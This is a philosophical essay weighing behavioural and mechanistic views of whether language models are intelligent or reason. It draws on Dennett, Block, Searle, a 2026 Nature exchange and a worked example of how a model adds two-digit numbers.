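The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that words such as "believes" and "wants" describe patterns in behaviour, and that these patterns are real if they let us predict what would otherwise be very hard to predict. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined a Martian who can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of their particles. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Someone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only with a vast calculation, and would be amazed that a person could do it without the calculation.

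On Dennett's view, two systems with different internals can have the same belief if the same pattern fits both. The pattern has to continue in new situations, though, so a good test score isn't enough. The copies of BERT labelled sentence pairs correctly on a standard test but failed when the subject and object changed places. They didn't fit the pattern of understanding those sentences, even before anyone tried the new examples.

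Block's lookup table is a difficult case for Dennett because it fits the pattern of an intelligent speaker until its entries run out. Dennett replied that nobody could build such a table, but a supporter of Block could object that whether the table is intelligent should not depend on whether we can build it.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already have general intelligence. They informally defined a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their main argument, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we should judge machines the way we judge other people, by how they talk, act and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. In their view, no single observation is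 decisive, but the evidence adds up.

Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues used. The lowest requires adequate conversation and basic literacy, the next requires expert work in several fields, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that leading models meet the lower two, and that few people meet the highest. They also reject several supposed requirements for intelligence. They conclude that it doesn't depend on being able to move, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also say it doesn't require setting one's own goals, since an oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent.

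Some objections concern the definition of general intelligence rather than what the models can do. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require physical skills that humans have. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable.

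Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in a letter to *Nature*, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three argue that developers can train for benchmarks, so high scores are poor evidence of flexibility in unfamiliar conditions. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could do the same with new photographs, but nobody would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

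Marcus and his co-authors take their main example with language models from a 2025 study that asked models and people to judge the reliability of news sources. They say that the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, they say, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Gilestro says that in the same study the models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people, who weren't experts, did no better than chance. Yet the researchers, by his account, treated the models' success as an illusion of knowledge.

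Gilestro is right that different criteria aren't necessarily worse. But overconfidence when there is little evidence is a fault, even in a system with a good average score. It is also a difference in behaviour, which an evaluator could measure by recording confidence as well as verdicts. She could then invent a news outlet whose articles sound reputable but contain false claims, and check whether the models rate it highly. If they do, they are relying too much on style.

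The letter's strongest argument is therefore compatible with a behavioural definition. Marcus and his co-authors even cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't refer to mechanism, as the original meaning of general intelligence. They mainly object that the tests cover too few of the environments in which an intelligent system should succeed. Chen and colleagues could answer this objection with results from less familiar environments, without making any claim about how the models work.

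### Whether "token prediction" explains the answers

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter published in *Nature* in April, argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes. Vannacci says we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we built language models and know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". He considers this a sufficient explanation of their behaviour, so anyone who wants to add intelligence to it would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the models do. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, his longer article in Italian, adds that a system can be too complex to follow step by step without being mysterious in principle.

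"Token prediction" can refer to the goal of the first stage of training, the form of the output, or the procedure a trained network uses to choose a token. Researchers know the first two, but these don't explain why a model answers 95 to 36 + 59. A model that had memorised the sum would have the same training goal and form of output as one that worked it out. The two small networks that appear to add on a clock face in different ways also shared a training goal, so that goal can't explain the difference between them.

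An evolutionary explanation would have the same gap. Natural selection may help explain why people have brains that can learn arithmetic, but we can't learn from it whether a particular child carried the 1 or remembered the answer. In Marr's terms, we need a description at the algorithmic level to know the child's method.

Vannacci's standard of proof also has the odd consequence that if neuroscientists traced every step by which a brain does algebra, we would no longer need to call the person intelligent, because a known mechanism would fully account for the behaviour. Knowing how a system works can show that it isn't intelligent, as it does with Block's table, but only because of what the mechanism is. Gilestro similarly argues that if "it only predicts tokens" ruled out reasoning, "it only passes electrical signals" would rule out reasoning in brains.

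Gilestro's comparison shows that the inference is invalid, but it is not evidence that models reason. The training goal does explain some of their behaviour, and was the basis for predicting that GPT-4 would decode a cipher more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats phrases such as "pattern matching" and "stochastic parrots" as claims about ability. If models learn only shallow patterns, they should do badly on material unlike their training data. Such phrases are useful when they lead to testable predictions like this one.

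### What we know besides the behaviour

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better reason for treating people and machines differently in a comment at Daily Nous. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough if she learns that many people have been making imitation fruit and the shop may have some. When we judge another person, we know that the behaviour comes from a human brain, and our own case tells us roughly what that involves. When we judge a language model, we know that engineers built it to produce humanlike text. Maudlin argues that taking this into account is sound reasoning, not bias.

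Konigsberg makes the same argument about pain. When someone says she is in pain, we also know that she has a nervous system, that she learned the word as a child when she was hurt, and that pain helped her ancestors survive. We have none of this evidence when a machine produces the same sentence.

These arguments are about what we can infer, and they don't require defining intelligence by how a system processes information. Someone who defines intelligence by behaviour can accept that a machine's exam results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere than a person's are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the example of IQ tests. In people, scores on the test puzzles may correlate with a wider set of abilities. Nobody has shown that they do in language models, so a model's high score is mainly evidence that it can solve such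 puzzles.

Background knowledge can also matter less as other evidence comes in. A shopper who suspects an apple is wax can cut it open. Gilestro imagines that a probe from another planet contained a system identical to one of today's language models. He expects many people would be more willing to call it intelligent if they didn't know how it was made. He accepts that a system's origin is evidence about it, but asks how much it should still count once researchers have studied the system's behaviour and internals. Maudlin might give the probe's contents more credit if they had evolved, but he also says that output alone could never be enough. That is a claim about what intelligence is, and its support comes from the lookup table example, not the fruit example.

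### Mechanisms unlike ours

Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to conclude that a model lacks an ability just because it solves a problem by a different mechanism from people. They think evaluators should use both behavioural tests and studies of the internals to find out which capacities models have and how far those capacities extend. Evaluators can reasonably reject a method because it breaks down on longer problems, but it is a mistake to assume that a method will break down, or doesn't count, because people don't use it.

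Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same cognitive mechanisms. Familiarity is only a resemblance to ourselves, so a lack of it doesn't make a system less intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

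Image classifiers can label pictures accurately but fail when someone alters a picture in ways people can't see. Critics took these failures as proof that the classifiers had no grasp of the categories, but research published in 2019 found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. People have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude from this example that one bizarre failure doesn't disprove general intelligence. One impressive success isn't enough to establish it either, for the same reason.

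They also deny that anyone can rank all minds on a single scale, because there is no neutral way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. Legg and Hutter's formula assigns these weights, but the weights depend on the choice of programming language, so the objection still partly applies.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, apply a similar view to models that write out their steps. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information using one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that this can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model that imitates someone thinking aloud and corrects a mistake in what it has written is reasoning, even if it understands nothing. People also use rules of thumb that they couldn't justify. Kempt and Lavie admit that the models' reasoning is brittle, because they lack common sense and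 a connection to the physical world.

Kempt and Lavie's argument is most convincing when the written steps contribute to the answer. In the maze experiments, invalid traces helped about as much as valid ones, so an evaluator applying their view would have to check that changing a step changes what follows. This check concerns the process, so their definition isn't quite as behavioural as they suggest.

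A single model may also use several kinds of process. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish between having a concept, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle that connects the facts. They argue that a model can do all three and still rely on memorised associations for many questions. If so, "Does this model reason?" may have no single answer, and an evaluator should ask which process handles the task she cares about.

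### The mimicry trap and its limits

Gilestro worries about sceptics whom no evidence could persuade. He describes a "mimicry trap", in which a sceptic is already committed to the view that a certain kind of being can't have an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic reclassifies it as imitation and keeps the original view.

One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman who wrote accomplished poetry in eighteenth-century Boston. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had written her poems. Thomas Jefferson later conceded that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but denied that it could produce a poet. The examiners asked a question that evidence could answer, but Jefferson dismissed her work in a way that no poem could disprove. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing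 only the form of the arguments, not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything in the debate about AI.

To find out whether a sceptic's view is open to evidence, Gilestro would ask what result would make them concede that a system is no longer merely imitating. The sceptic must name a test that someone could run, set a standard that would also count for a person or an animal, and commit to it before seeing the result. He argues that the philosopher Luciano Floridi's position doesn't meet these requirements. On Gilestro's reading, Floridi defines intelligence as requiring the processing of meanings and describes language models as processing only the form of text. It follows that the models aren't intelligent, but nothing a model did could count against that description.

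Gilestro also appeals to simplicity. If "real" understanding makes no difference to a system's behaviour or internals, he sees no reason to believe that a system without it is missing anything. This is a serious problem for Searle, who offers no experiment that would distinguish a program that understands from one that doesn't. It isn't a problem for Block, because the property he describes does make a difference to a system's internals. The claim that a model is reasoning when it works out its answers, but not when it retrieves them, would also satisfy Gilestro's principle.

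Gilestro's test should also apply to people who think models are intelligent. He partly accepts this and suggests that researchers who start from that view should ask which failures would make them revise it. Anyone who blames every failure on a bad prompt is as closed to evidence as the sceptics he describes.

Konigsberg thinks the behavioural side makes the larger error. He compares AI evaluation with psychology before the late 1950s, when many psychologists refused to discuss internal processes. In 1923, Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, and Konigsberg believes that AI researchers now treat reasoning as whatever reasoning benchmarks measure. Psychology improved when researchers began to propose internal processes and look for their effects. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object.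 Response times rose by about a second for every 60 degrees of rotation between the two views, as if people were turning the object in their minds.

Konigsberg is right that a score can't show which process produced it. But Shepard and Metzler got their evidence from behaviour alone, by timing people's answers. Their experiment supports asking about mechanisms, and it also shows that behaviour can help answer such questions when researchers record more than the number of correct answers. Konigsberg goes too far when he says that AI evaluation offers no way to ask whether a system reasons or remembers, since tests such as HANS provide one for particular shortcuts.

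*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* examines the more specific claim that a language model can be a theory of the human mind. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its creators present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. The LAPITHS researchers call it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's output with a theory of how people produce the same output. They report that on one standard decision task, other language models given only information about the task's structure matched human choices about as well as Centaur did.

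The LAPITHS researchers compare systems like Centaur to aeroplanes, which fly but don't explain how birds fly. This is a good argument against using Centaur as a theory of human thought, which would need a humanlike mechanism. But it doesn't show that a system lacks an ability, because aeroplanes do fly. The researchers also say that current systems aren't "cognitive" in a sense that requires some structural similarity to natural minds. Using that definition to deny that a model can solve a problem would be mechanistic chauvinism.

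### One way of adding, several verdicts

To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path for a rough total (about 92) and another for the last digit (5). This case is useful for comparing these views because researchers have a fairly detailed account of the method. Suppose this account is complete and the model usually gets two-digit sums right.

| View | What matters | Can the model add two-digit numbers? |
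|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, Morris | Results across a range of tasks | Yes, to the extent that its answers are right |
| Block | Whether it works out the answer | Probably, because it combines partial results |
| Searle | Whether it understands numbers | It gives right answers, but running the program isn't enough for understanding |
| Dennett | Whether treating it as adding predicts what it does | Yes, for as long as the predictions hold |
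| Millière and Rathkopf | Whether it succeeds under fair conditions | Yes, even though people are taught another method |
| LAPITHS | Whether it works as people do | It may add, but it doesn't explain how people carry |

Block's verdict is only probable because the path for the last digit may itself be a small lookup table, with an entry for 6 and 9. But a child who adds by carrying also remembers that 6 and 9 make 15, and using a stored fact as one step in a calculation is different from storing every answer.

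In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers described a test for whether a disagreement is only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. If supporters of Morris and LAPITHS stop saying "cognitive", they can agree that the model gets its sums right and that its method differs from carrying. They were interested in different things. Searle and his critics would still disagree about whether a program could be enough for understanding, so their dispute isn't merely verbal, but both sides would make the same prediction about the next sum.

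A disagreement about whether the model carries does lead to different predictions. In a simplified version of the two-path method, the model picks the number closest to its rough total that has the right last digit. If the rough total for 36 + 59 slips from 92 to 88, the answer becomes 85. A carrying program that drops the 1 also gives 85, so that mistake wouldn't distinguish the two methods. But 32 + 57 involves no carry, so a program whose only fault is dropping carries will always answer 89, while a two-path model whose rough total slips to 95 will answer 99.

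The methods should also give different answers on longer numbers. For 4,736 + 2,859, a rough total within 50 of the right answer leaves about ten possible answers that end in 5. A model with only these two paths would often get the first and last digits right and a middle digit wrong, while a carrying program would return 7,595 using the same steps as before. Chen and colleagues have this kind of disagreement with Marcus and his co-authors about how well models will cope with unfamiliar tasks, and they could settle much of it by agreeing on the tasks in advance.

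The definition of "reasoning" can depend more on mechanism than the definition of "intelligence". People usually call someone intelligent because of what she can do in many situations, so it makes sense to define intelligence by a wide range of abilities and use the mechanism as evidence of how far they extend. "Reasoning" refers partly to a process. A student who recites a memorised proof isn't reasoning, even if every line is correct. In this sense, a system reasons when it reaches an answer through intermediate results, whether or not a person would use the same ones. The two-path model does this in a modest way when it combines "about 92" with "ends in 5", but the table program doesn't when it looks up 95 at row 36, column 59.
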